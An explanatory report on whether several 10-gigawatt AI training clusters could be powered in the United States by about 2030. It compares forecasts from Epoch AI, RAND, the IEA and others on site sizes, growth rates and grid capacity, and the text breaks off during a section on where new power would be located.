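# Could several 10-gigawatt AI clusters be built at once? Power supply, and the division of computing among companies, governments and militaries

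## What is a 10-gigawatt AI cluster, and where did the figure come from?

An AI cluster is a group of AI chips connected to work on one job, usually training a large AI model. Companies tend to describe a cluster's size by the electric power it uses, because electricity supply is the main factor in where a cluster can be built and how large it can grow. AI companies are now building sites that each draw about one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, which is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Since 2024, researchers and company executives have also discussed 10 GW, sometimes for a single cluster and sometimes for everything a company plans to build. Whether a country could power several 10 GW clusters at once, and who would get to use them, depends first on what the 10 GW figure covers.

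### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 1 gigawatt (GW). A cluster that drew 10 GW continuously would use about ten times as much electricity as Seattle.

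A site needs power for cooling and loses some in power conversion, in addition to what its computing hardware uses. Engineers call the ratio of the site's total power to the hardware's power its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is about 1.2 to 1.4 at peak. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) calculates a training cluster's *facility power* by multiplying the hardware's *IT power* by this ratio. Epoch AI's October 2025 article *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* does this for one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, a cabinet holding 72 graphics processors (GPUs). It starts from the rack's rated 132 kilowatts, adds 10% for other computing equipment and multiplies by a PUE of 1.35, which gives 196 kilowatts of facility power. At the same PUE, 10 GW of IT power requires about 13.5 GW of facility power, while 10 GW of facility power leaves about 7.4 GW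 for computing. Because the grid has to supply the facility power, a "10 GW cluster" is best understood as one that draws 10 GW in all, cooling included, on one site or on several linked ones.

Power plant capacity is also measured in two ways. *Nameplate capacity* is the most a plant can produce under ideal conditions, and *firm capacity* is the part that planners count on when demand is highest. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a data center relying on its own gas generators must install 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand. A 10 GW cluster powered this way would need 13 to 17 GW of generators.

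*Peak demand* is the highest total draw on a grid in a year, and the grid must be able to meet it. US peak demand was 745 GW in 2024, according to *The AI Power Surge*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Average demand is much lower. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that US data centers used more than 200 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2025, or 4.8% of the country's electricity use. That implies total use of about 4,200 TWh, or average demand of about 480 GW.

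### Ten gigawatts in proportion

Ten gigawatts multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year makes 87.6 TWh. This is a ceiling, since a site seldom runs at full draw all year, but it allows a comparison:

| Compared with | Size | Share equal to one 10 GW cluster | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity use in a year | about 4,200 TWh | 2.1% | derived from *AI for AI* |
| US peak demand, 2024 | 745 GW | 1.3% | CSIS |
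| Texas grid, 2024 peak | 85 GW | 12% | CSIS |
| New York peak, summer 2023 | about 33 GW | 30% | CSIS |
| All the world's data centers, 2025 | 485 TWh | 18% | IEA |

One cluster would add little to national electricity demand but a great deal to any state's. Five would use about a tenth of US electricity, add nearly 7% to the national peak, and use 90% as much electricity as all the world's data centers did in 2025. No single US plant could supply even one cluster, because the country's ten largest power plants have capacities of 3 to 7 GW, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*.

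### What the power would run

At 196 kilowatts a rack, 10 GW can power about 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Each rack can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second, so the cluster's maximum is about 1.8 × 10²². Epoch AI assumed that training would achieve 30% of this maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and estimated that a 100-day run would perform roughly 5 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about a hundred times as many as were used to train Grok 4, the xAI model whose training run was then the largest. In October 2025 the cluster would have roughly matched all the AI chips in use in the world.

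These counts apply to one generation of chips, and builders of a 10 GW cluster won't use GB200s if something better is on sale. A more durable unit is the *H100-equivalent*, which measures computing capacity by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 200,000 H100s and drew an estimated 300 megawatts in March 2025. At that rate, 10 GW would power just under 7 million H100s. With GB200 racks, it would power about 9 million H100-equivalents. The same paper extends recent trends to 2030 and arrives at 20 million H100-equivalents on 9 GW, from only 2 million physical chips, each far more powerful and power-hungry than an H100. Racks are changing even faster. The IEA expects the power density of AI servers to rise fourfold between 2025 and 2027, which would cut the number of racks in a 10 GW cluster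 to about a quarter. A gigawatt figure is therefore a good guide to the load on the grid, but estimating computing capacity from it also requires knowing the year and the chip.

### How 10 GW became a reference point

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularize the figure. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* has a chapter called *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, which includes a table projecting that the largest training cluster would need about 100 megawatts in 2024, 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. He wrote that "Where do I find 10GW?" was already a favorite topic of conversation in San Francisco.

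Aschenbrenner called his numbers rough. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he put at 10 megawatts in 2022, and assumed that computing capacity would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. He also assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, so power grew as fast as computing. His power projection depends heavily on that second assumption. In the same year, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the power of training clusters had grown by a factor of 2.2 a year and projected 1 GW for 2028, a tenth of Aschenbrenner's figure. His projections for the earlier years have held up better than this contrast might suggest. Colossus had a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts when it held 100,000 H100s, and gigawatt sites did follow. But a correct guess about 2024 is weak evidence that clusters will grow from 1 GW to 10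 GW in two years. He may have been too cautious about what a cluster of that size could do. Using newer data, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that a data center of the scale expected for about 2028 could train a model some ten times larger than he had estimated.

Later forecasts moved the date to around 2030. In early 2025 RAND, a US policy research institute, published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim. According to its key findings, as reported in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, a single training run could need up to 1 GW at one site in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030 if training continued to grow as it had. In April 2025 *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected 9 GW for the leading machine in 2030, by doubling the power of Colossus every year. The two forecasts are similar, but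 both extend the same recent growth, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

The most careful of these forecasts came in August 2025 from Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electric power sector. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) derives the growth in power from three trends. The computation used to train the largest models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The forecasters expected better hardware to improve energy efficiency by 33% to 52% a year. They also expected training runs to lengthen by 10% to 20% a year, which lowers the power needed by spreading the work over more days. Dividing the growth in computation by middle values for the other two gives 4.2 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15, or about 2.6-fold growth in power each year. The published range was 2.2 to 2.9, which Epoch AI translated into 4 to 16 GW for the largest single run in 2030. Ten gigawatts is well inside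 that range, but 5 GW is also within it. The figures describe what developers would want if trends continued. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, and it doubted in particular that the upper end was feasible by 2030.

Companies then began to announce deals measured in gigawatts. In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent for "at least 10 gigawatts of AI datacenters" (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in total, in stages as each gigawatt was deployed. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026.

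### A site, a training run or a company's total

These similar figures refer to different things. Aschenbrenner's 10 GW was for one training cluster, which he pictured as a single facility. RAND's figure was for one training run, by default in one location, although its researchers noted that new training methods could spread the load across sites. Epoch AI and EPRI also forecast the power needed for a single run, but left open how many sites it would occupy. The OpenAI and Nvidia agreement set a total for one company, to be reached in stages across multiple data centers, and did not imply that any 10 GW cluster would be built. Bloomberg's *Nvidia, OpenAI Make $100 Billion Deal to Build Data Centers* (2025) also described multiple data centers, with capacity for both training and running models.

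One 10 GW figure refers to a single site. Epoch AI notes that Crusoe, a data center developer, has said the 1.8 GW campus it is building in Wyoming with the company Tallgrass could grow to 10 GW. This describes the design and is far from an order for the remaining 8 GW. The 10 GW in TweakTown's headline was RAND's estimate of the power that all AI data centers together might add in 2025.

Confusing a company's total power with the power used by a single training run can throw an estimate off by a factor of three or more. In August 2025 Epoch AI judged that AI's power use was split about equally among training, experiments and *inference*, the running of finished models for users. If that split held, a company with 10 GW in total could give a single training run only about 3 GW, and one that wanted a 10 GW run would need about 30 GW. The real requirement might be lower, because a company can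 move chips from one use to another, but several 10 GW training runs at once would still be a far larger undertaking than several companies with 10 GW each.

### Why a developer would want one very large cluster

AI models have tended to improve as the computation used to train them increases, and developers do not want to wait years for the result. The run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations that takes 100 days on 10 GW would take 1,000 days on 1 GW with the same chips, and by then competitors would be several generations ahead. Ten separate 1 GW clusters could train ten models in 100 days, but each model would get only a tenth of the computation.

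Chips training the same model must work in synchronized rounds. In each round, every chip processes a share of the data and calculates how the model should change, and the chips combine their results before the next round begins. In Epoch AI's example, a round lasts about five seconds and the training run needs 1.8 million of them. Fast fiber links can make distant sites work as one cluster, but each link adds a point of failure, and each site needs its own permits and workforce. A single campus can also run training methods that require more communication between chips, if those turn out to matter. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to prefer one large campus where they can get it.

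The argument for putting all 10 GW in one place applies mainly to training. One user's request to a chatbot does not depend on another's, so a company can serve its customers from many smaller sites. Even within training, Epoch AI expected much of a 10 GW cluster's computing to go to producing synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many separate attempts at a task and learns from the results. Both are easier to divide among sites than the initial training on a large body of text, so the more developers rely on them, the weaker the case for a single site.

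## How large are today's AI sites, and when might one reach 10 gigawatts?

The largest AI site now in operation has about an eighth of the power capacity of a 10 GW cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power in November 2026, or roughly 1.2 GW of facility power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee came next with about 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The site figures are capacities, so actual use may be lower.

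New Carlisle leads in power but not in computing, because some chips do more work per watt than others. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest, with about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in China. The record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. Those rates imply that computing per watt at the leading sites has risen by about 40% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same rate for AI hardware in general.

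Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI expects these five to be the largest once their current building plans are complete:

| Site | Projected IT power | Expected completion | Share of the 8.3 GW of IT power in a 10 GW cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 | 27% |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 | 23% |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 | 21% |
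| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 2028 | 20% |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 | 18% |

The last column assumes a PUE of 1.2, so 10 GW of facility power leaves about 8.3 GW for computing. The five sites together would have 9.1 GW of IT power, slightly more than one 10 GW cluster needs, but they have five different owners. Aschenbrenner's projection for 2026 was about right, but in 2028 the largest site on Epoch AI's list would draw about 2.7 GW, far short of the 10 GW he projected.

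### How outsiders estimate a site's power

Most of these numbers are estimates, because companies rarely disclose enough to calculate a site's power directly. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It then studies each one with satellite images, permits, company disclosures and sometimes drone or thermal images.

If Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips at a site, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Those details are hard to get, so it usually has to estimate power from the cooling equipment, which is less reliable. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling units on and around a building limit how much hardware can run inside, and they are visible in satellite images. Permits occasionally show what a company plans to build and how far it has got.

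Satellite images do not show how fast the fans turn. Epoch AI found that, depending on fan speed, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. In practice, the model has been more accurate than that. It was almost exactly right at the two sites where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, though two is a small sample, and within a factor of 1.5 where there was some other check, such as a chip count.

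Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that range is about 740 to 1,450 MW. The estimates for Colossus 2 and Abilene both fall within that range, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The Colossus 2 estimate is more certain than most because the site's owner has disclosed more about it.

To estimate facility power, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better evidence for a site. Companies and utilities often quote facility power, and often for the finished campus rather than the part already running. Their figures for a site can therefore be much higher than Epoch AI's without contradicting them.

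The database covers 86 sites, mostly in the United States, that together have an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. That is too little to give a world total, but it is probably enough to identify the largest sites, because Epoch AI has looked for those first and a gigawatt campus is easy to see from above.

### Two extrapolations to 10 GW

Past growth gives one estimate of when a site might reach 10 GW. Epoch AI picked out every date since mid-2024 on which a site surpassed all earlier ones in IT power. There were six such records:

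- 237 MW at Google's Papillion site in August 2024
- 278 MW at the first Colossus in February 2025
- 398, 626 and 910 MW at New Carlisle between June 2025 and March 2026
- 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026

An exponential curve through these points grows 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. New Carlisle regained the record in October 2026 with 1,037 MW. At that rate, the record would reach 8.3 GW, eight times as much, after three more doublings, or 30 months, in April 2029.

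The sites already under construction suggest slower growth. On current plans, the record will rise from 1,037 MW in October 2026 to 2,263 MW in May 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin is due to be complete. That is a factor of 2.2 in 19 months, or a doubling about every 17 months. At that rate, reaching 8.3 GW would take another 1.9 doublings, or about 31 months, until the end of 2030.

The dates move considerably with the assumed rate:

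| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | One site reaches 10 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Past records, fast end of Epoch AI's 90% range | 8 months | October 2028 |
| Past records, central estimate | 10 months | April 2029 |
| Past records, slow end of the range | 13 months | January 2030 |
| Sites under construction, October 2026 to May 2028 | 17 months | End of 2030 |
| Epoch AI's own fit to future records | 20 months | Mid-2031 |

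None of these dates is a forecast. The April 2029 date rests on six records in 22 months, half of them at one campus. To test how much errors in its data might matter, Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and power figures 10,000 times, refitting the curve each time. In most of these runs, growth was between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold a year. Extending the October 2026 record at those rates gives dates from late 2028 to the end of 2031. Every date in the table is also later than May 2028, when Epoch AI ended its own projection so that it would look about as far ahead as the records go back.

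The end-of-2030 date has even less support, since it depends on the planned size and completion date of one site, Fairwater. There is some evidence of a real slowdown. The three record-setting sites due in 2028 are each about half as large as the past trend predicts, and a statistical test favored a curve that bends in 2026, where the projected records begin, over one with constant growth. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence at most, because it comes from five projected records.

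Growth could also be faster or slower than the plans suggest. Epoch AI lists a site only after construction has started, so its data leave out any large project that breaks ground in 2027, even one that could be running by late 2028. The completion dates for listed sites depend on construction schedules, which technical problems or local opposition could delay.

### How fast one site can grow

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. For each site, Epoch AI tries to date the start of construction, the first use of power and the point at which the whole campus can draw 1 GW. It counts construction as starting with visible land clearing or a permit. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to install racks and networks. It sets a later date if the cooling or power equipment is not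 yet in place. The full wait is longer, because these dates exclude the time companies spend beforehand finding land and arranging a power supply.

Colossus 2 grew exceptionally quickly, from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026, or about 90 MW a month, according to Epoch AI's site data. Hyperion is taking longer. Epoch AI's entries for it begin in December 2024, and as of June 2026 Epoch AI expected no computing to run there before 2028.

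These rates are a better guide than the doubling times to what a 10 GW site would involve. At the pace of Colossus 2, installing the site's 8.3 GW of IT power would take nearly eight years. To finish by April 2029, a company that broke ground in December 2026 would have to add an average of 300 MW a month from the first day, more than three times that pace. To finish by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 175 MW a month, or twice the pace. Neither pace can be ruled out, since a company can put up many buildings at once if it has the workers, equipment and power. But to meet the April 2029 date, a company would have to start very soon on a site almost four times as large as Fairwater.

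### How much AI capacity the world has

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centers had a total capacity of about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, close to New York State's peak electricity demand. One 10 GW cluster would equal a third of that capacity. Its share of the world's computing power would be higher, because new chips do more computation per watt than the older ones in the total.

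Epoch AI has also published a figure of "over 10 GW", which counts only the world's AI chips. This is consistent with the 30 GW figure, because GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data center, or 12 GW out of 30. The rest goes to other computing equipment, cooling and losses. The 30 GW figure is the right one to compare with a planned 10 GW cluster, since both include everything on the site.

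The IEA does its own satellite tracking of "AI factories", its term for advanced data centers designed specifically for AI. In November 2026 it counted 93 large ones with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* (Udinmwen 2026) describes the 50 GW as electricity that the sites could consume, which suggests facility power. The sites average about 0.54 GW, so one 10 GW cluster would match 18 or 19 average sites. The IEA's 50 GW is a projection for large sites only, while Epoch AI's 30 GW was existing capacity at sites of every size, so the IEA figure is not an update of Epoch AI's.

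The two organizations broadly agree about the speed of growth. Earlier in 2026 the IEA found that the capacity of AI factories had more than tripled in 18 months, so it had doubled in less than a year. Electricity use by data centers of all kinds has grown much more slowly, by 17% in 2025 according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Most data centers still do other work, and the fast growth is in those built for AI.

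### What companies announce and what they build

Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center program, shows how far planned capacity can exceed operating capacity. In April 2026, Epoch AI found 0.3 GW in operation, all of it in Abilene. Six more US sites were under construction, and Epoch AI projected that the program would exceed 9 GW by 2029, a thirtyfold increase in about three years.

Abilene has grown quickly since then, from 211 MW of IT power in January 2026 to about 824 MW in November. The other six sites, which account for most of the 9 GW, had no computing capacity in Epoch AI's June 2026 data. Epoch AI expected the next one, in Shackelford County, Texas, to start up around January 2027. Even if every site opens on time, Stargate will be close to 10 GW only as a total across its seven sites. They would average 1.3 GW each, and the largest, in New Mexico, would draw 2.1 to 2.5 GW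 depending on its PUE.

Stargate is further along than most proposals, since construction has started at all seven sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks 377 data center projects of more than 100 MW announced since early 2021, including some for purposes other than AI. Proposals from 2021 to 2023 totaled 36 GW, compared with 89 GW in 2024 and 181 GW in 2025. AI accounted for almost 60% of the 2025 total, or about 105 GW, which is over three times the AI capacity that existed worldwide at the end of that year.

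Much of this will probably never exist. By January 2026, the 250 projects announced between 2021 and 2024 stood as follows:

| Status | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| First phases running | 12% |
| In planning or development, nothing running yet | 37% |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 48% |
| Canceled | 3% |

Few projects have been cancelled, but about half are in doubt. Some delayed projects may still be built, and some that seem on track may not go ahead.

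Uptime Institute expects half of the proposed projects to go ahead and half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in use. This rough calculation leaves out any power used by sites that open but stay smaller than planned, which would push the share above 25%. A quarter of the 306 GW proposed since 2021 would be about 77 GW, some of it not for AI.

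The gap between plans and construction is wider for data centers' own power plants. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of IEA findings, puts the generating capacity proposed at data centers at 70 GW, of which 5.6 GW (8%) was under construction. A low share is normal when many proposals are recent, but it means companies have yet to start building most of the power plants that their largest campuses would need.

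Construction is still substantial. In June 2026 the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counted 21 large AI data centers being built in the United States alone, though they are much smaller than the campuses in the most ambitious announcements.

At least two proposed campuses have a headline figure of 10 GW or more. One is the Wyoming campus that Crusoe says could grow from 1.8 GW to 10 GW. The other is in Amarillo, Texas, where Fermi America and the Texas Tech University System announced an 11 GW campus in March 2025, with nuclear, gas, solar and wind power on site. Uptime Institute includes the 11 GW in a total for on-site power, so the figure may refer to generating capacity rather than the data centers' demand. The data centers would then draw less than 11 GW, because a site that generates its own power needs spare capacity.

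Even when a site's owner is wealthy, the part under construction can be much smaller than the site's listed size. Uptime Institute lists Meta's Hyperion campus at 7 GW, but supporting the IT power that Epoch AI expects there in 2028 would take about 2 GW.

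## How much new power can the United States supply by 2030?

RAND estimates that the United States could gain about 82 GW of dependable power capacity by 2030, after allowing for plant closures and failed projects. That would be enough for five 10 GW clusters, but the likely growth in demand from homes, factories and other data centers would leave too little for even one. Some other estimates leave room for three or four, mostly because they count spare capacity at existing plants or do not deduct closures.

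### From 300 GW of plans to 82 GW

RAND started with plans for 300 GW of nameplate capacity, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). Of this, 151 GW was at plants that would feed the grid and 149 GW was *behind the meter*, meaning on customers' own sites. After RAND's deductions, 82 GW (27%) remained, with 33 GW for the grid and 49 GW behind the meter.

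Figures that RAND (2025) published earlier allow a rough breakdown of the grid portion:

| Step | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Planned plants feeding the grid, nameplate | 151 GW |
| Projects that fail, and capacity unavailable at peak | −74 GW |
| Existing plants that close | −44 GW |
| Net gain at peak | 33 GW |

RAND calculated that delaying half of the scheduled retirements would keep 22 GW available, so the retirements total about 44 GW. Subtracting them leaves the 74 GW. Combining the two publications seems reasonable because their baselines are nearly the same. In the earlier one, raising completion rates by five percentage points adds 26 GW and brings the net gain to 58 GW, which implies a baseline of 32 GW.

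Completion rates matter because developers abandon most of the power plants they propose. A new plant must join an interconnection queue, the waiting list for grid studies and a connection. As many as 85% of the projects that enter never connect, including some with signed agreements, according to Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. RAND found that raising completion rates would add 5 GW per percentage point. That implies about 500 GW of proposed projects, more than three times the 151 GW of planned grid plants, so RAND probably removed many doubtful projects before arriving at 151 GW.

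The reliability discount converts nameplate capacity to firm capacity, using an accreditation factor for each type of plant. A 100 MW solar farm with a factor of 20% counts as 20 MW. Solar farms produce nothing on a winter evening. Gas plants and batteries have high factors, though batteries run down after some hours. The discount affects much of what developers plan to build. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that solar and batteries make up two-thirds of the additions that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces grid reliability standards, expects over ten years.

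RAND's deduction for retirements covers old coal and gas plants. A new plant that replaces one of these does nothing to serve new demand.

RAND counts only 49 GW of the 149 GW behind the meter because it includes only what can lower demand on the grid at peak. That 49 GW is about 60% of the 82 GW total, and it may be the less certain part. If it consists largely of the data center power plants that the IEA tracks, construction has not started on most of it. RAND also assumed that data centers would never reduce their demand when the grid is short of power, which makes its estimate stricter than one that allows for flexible load.

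Even the discounted gain of 33 GW by 2030 would require adding more than 6 GW a year, and recent growth has been slower than that. Between 2024 and 2025, batteries, wind and solar added 23 GW of peak-hour capacity across North America, while fossil-fueled capacity fell by 21 GW, for a net gain of 2 GW from these sources. NERC said that total capacity had fallen short of its projections for the second year in a row because new plants connected late and some old ones closed unexpectedly.

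### A balance for one, three and five clusters

A grid needs more capacity than its expected peak demand, in case plants break down or the weather is extreme. With a reserve of 15%, a 10 GW cluster requires 11.5 GW of firm capacity, and 82 GW of capacity can support about 71 GW of new demand.

The balance must also include growth in demand from other users. *The arithmetic of availability* (Sercy and Reed, 2025), an analysis for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, uses a Department of Energy survey that puts demand growth outside data centers at 51 GW between 2025 and 2030. The survey's nine forecasts of demand growth from data centers of all kinds range from 33 to 109 GW. The table assumes that demand from data centers outside the clusters grows by 20 GW, well below the lowest of those forecasts.

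| | One cluster | Three clusters | Five clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 10 GW | 30 GW | 50 GW |
| Capacity required, with 15% reserve | 11.5 GW | 34.5 GW | 57.5 GW |
| Left from 82 GW | 70.5 GW | 47.5 GW | 24.5 GW |
| Left after other demand grows by 51 GW | 12 GW | −11 GW | −34 GW |
| Left after other data centers grow by 20 GW | −11 GW | −34 GW | −57 GW |

The new capacity could supply all five clusters if no other customers needed it. Demand growth outside data centers takes up about 59 GW, including reserves, which leaves enough for two clusters. The allowance for other data centers takes up that remaining capacity.

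The result depends heavily on the assumption that demand outside data centers grows by 51 GW. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), which compiles utility forecasts, puts that growth at 70 GW: 30 GW from manufacturing and other industry, 10 GW from oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW from everything else. That would leave room for only about 1 GW of new data centers of any kind. If other demand grew by only 30 GW, there would be room for about 41 GW.

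The answer also depends on how much generation companies build on site. RAND's 33 GW of net grid capacity could support about 29 GW of new demand, which is less than the expected growth outside data centers. If companies built none of the 49 GW of on-site generation, the new grid capacity would therefore leave no power for a cluster.

The clusters could be part of the data center growth that utilities already forecast. Grid Strategies attributes about 90 GW of the growth in utility forecasts to data centers, and five clusters would make up 50 GW of that. A company might also build one 10 GW cluster instead of ten smaller sites. Total demand would be the same, but the power would have to reach one site instead of ten.

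### Why other estimates leave more room

Three other estimates use different definitions of available capacity. The last column below applies a 15% reserve to each and then subtracts 51 GW for growth outside data centers, unless the forecasters had already done so:

| Estimate | Capacity available for growth | New data center demand it could support |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 65–90 GW | 6–27 GW |
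| RAND | 82 GW | 20 GW |
| Sercy and Reed | 118 GW | 52 GW |
| S&P Global | 70 GW, after other growth | 61 GW |

If other data centers take 20 GW, S&P Global's figure leaves enough power for four 10 GW clusters, and Sercy and Reed's figure leaves enough for three. The RAND and McKinsey figures don't leave enough for one.

Sercy and Reed expect 118 GW of new capacity to be available at peak demand: 37 GW from gas and nuclear plants, 26 GW from wind and solar, and 55 GW from storage and hybrid plants such as solar farms with batteries. They applied historical completion rates to the projects in interconnection queues, then adjusted for fast-track programs and for a 2025 law that they expect to reduce clean-energy completions. They estimate a need of 103 to 197 GW, so supply would be enough only if demand growth stayed near the low end of their range. That need includes a reserve of about 23%,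 which is larger than the one in the table. Using the larger reserve would lower the capacity left for data centers from 52 to 45 GW.

They don't mention subtracting retirements when they describe their method, which probably explains much of the gap with RAND. Subtracting the 44 GW of retirements implied by RAND's figures would reduce 118 GW to 74 GW and leave room for only 13 GW of new data centers.

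S&P Global analysts Levitt and Giuffre start their estimate from existing plants. In the tightest hours, US generators have about 70 GW more capacity than the grid uses. The analysts expect that surplus to stay roughly the same for the next few years, as new plants offset retirements and demand growth outside data centers. Expected data center requests total 85 GW, which would require about 100 GW of capacity including reserves. The national shortfall would be 30 GW, and worse in practice because many data centers are planned where there is little surplus.

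*Powering AI*, an analysis by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that existing plants that can run on demand have 40 GW of spare capacity and that another 100 GW of new capacity is committed. Retirements would remove 50 to 75 GW. With demand growing by about 120 GW, the country would be 30 to 55 GW short in 2030.

Much of the disagreement is about how much more power existing plants can supply. RAND's 82 GW counts only net additions. Adding McKinsey's 40 GW of headroom would raise the room for new data centers from 20 to 55 GW, enough for three clusters alongside 20 GW of other data centers. But McKinsey measures headroom above *steady* load, and some of that capacity may already serve as the reserve for hot afternoons and cold mornings. S&P Global's 70 GW is more relevant here because it refers to the hours when supply is tightest. Even so, spare capacity in one region can't serve a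 cluster in another without enough transmission between them.

### Inflated requests and uncertain forecasts

Connection requests suggest far more demand than any of these balances could meet. McKinsey found that requests from large customers were nine times the 2030 demand in its middle scenario. That is roughly 750 GW if the comparison uses the scenario's 84 GW of new IT power, or 1,100 GW if it uses the 120 GW of total new demand. Either figure at least equals the country's peak demand. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT was handling 410 GW of applications in 2026, nearly five times the capacity of its grid, according to CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design* (2026).

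Most of these requests will never turn into data centers. A company may apply in several places for one project to see which can supply power first. Early-stage developers also apply, hoping to sell a site with a connection to a richer company that will build on it. After American Electric Power introduced special terms for large customers in Ohio, requests there fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. Even when McKinsey counts only contracted projects and those likely to move forward within 12 months, the total is twice the demand it projects.

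Utilities screen requests before including them in their forecasts, but some of the inflation remains. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) puts forecast growth in peak demand at 166 GW by 2030, about 55% of it from data centers. Meeting that growth with a 15% reserve would take about 190 GW of capacity, more than twice RAND's 82 GW. Brooks and colleagues, who wrote their review for four environmental groups, argue that such forecasts are too high. Utilities rely on what customers tell them, can't easily detect duplicate projects, and in many states earn more when they build more. A 2023 Texas law requires ERCOT to include load data from transmission companies that are talking to large customers. ERCOT first presented this load as a separate scenario in 2024 and later added it to the main forecast (*Grid Insights Future Resource Adequacy*, 2025).

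As an alternative to the 90 GW in utility forecasts, Brooks and colleagues cite the investment bank TD Cowen's estimate that chip supply would limit growth in US data centers to 65 GW. The report they cite for it dates from May 2024, so it is weak evidence about chip supply now. Construction delays are better evidence that demand will grow more slowly than utilities expect. The research firm Sightline Climate found that about a third of data centers due to open within the year might open late or never, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Power Magazine reported in 2026 that several regions had lowered their demand forecasts because large customers were connecting slowly. ERCOT's forecast for the summer fell by 4.6%, partly because of better modeling of how data centers behave at peak demand.

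Longer-range forecasts have nevertheless kept rising. NERC's projection of ten-year growth in summer peak demand rose from 55 GW in 2022 to 80 GW in 2023, 132 GW in 2024 and 224 GW in 2025, according to a summary of its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%. That range is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. If total electricity use grows by 17%, as Levitt and Giuffre expect, EPRI's range implies that average data center demand will rise by about 28 to 72 GW. Five 10 GW clusters running near full power would exceed the low figure even if companies built no other data centers.

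Slow growth in other electricity demand would leave more power for the clusters. But if that growth is slow because transformers are scarce or connections take two years, the same problems would delay 10 GW clusters too, making it less likely that several will be running by 2030.

### Where the new power would be

National totals overstate what any one cluster could use. RAND found that most planned grid additions are in ERCOT's territory, which covers most of Texas. Other regions could see little net growth, or even a decline, once old plants close. Six regions account for over 80% of forecast demand growth through 2030, according to Grid Strategies.

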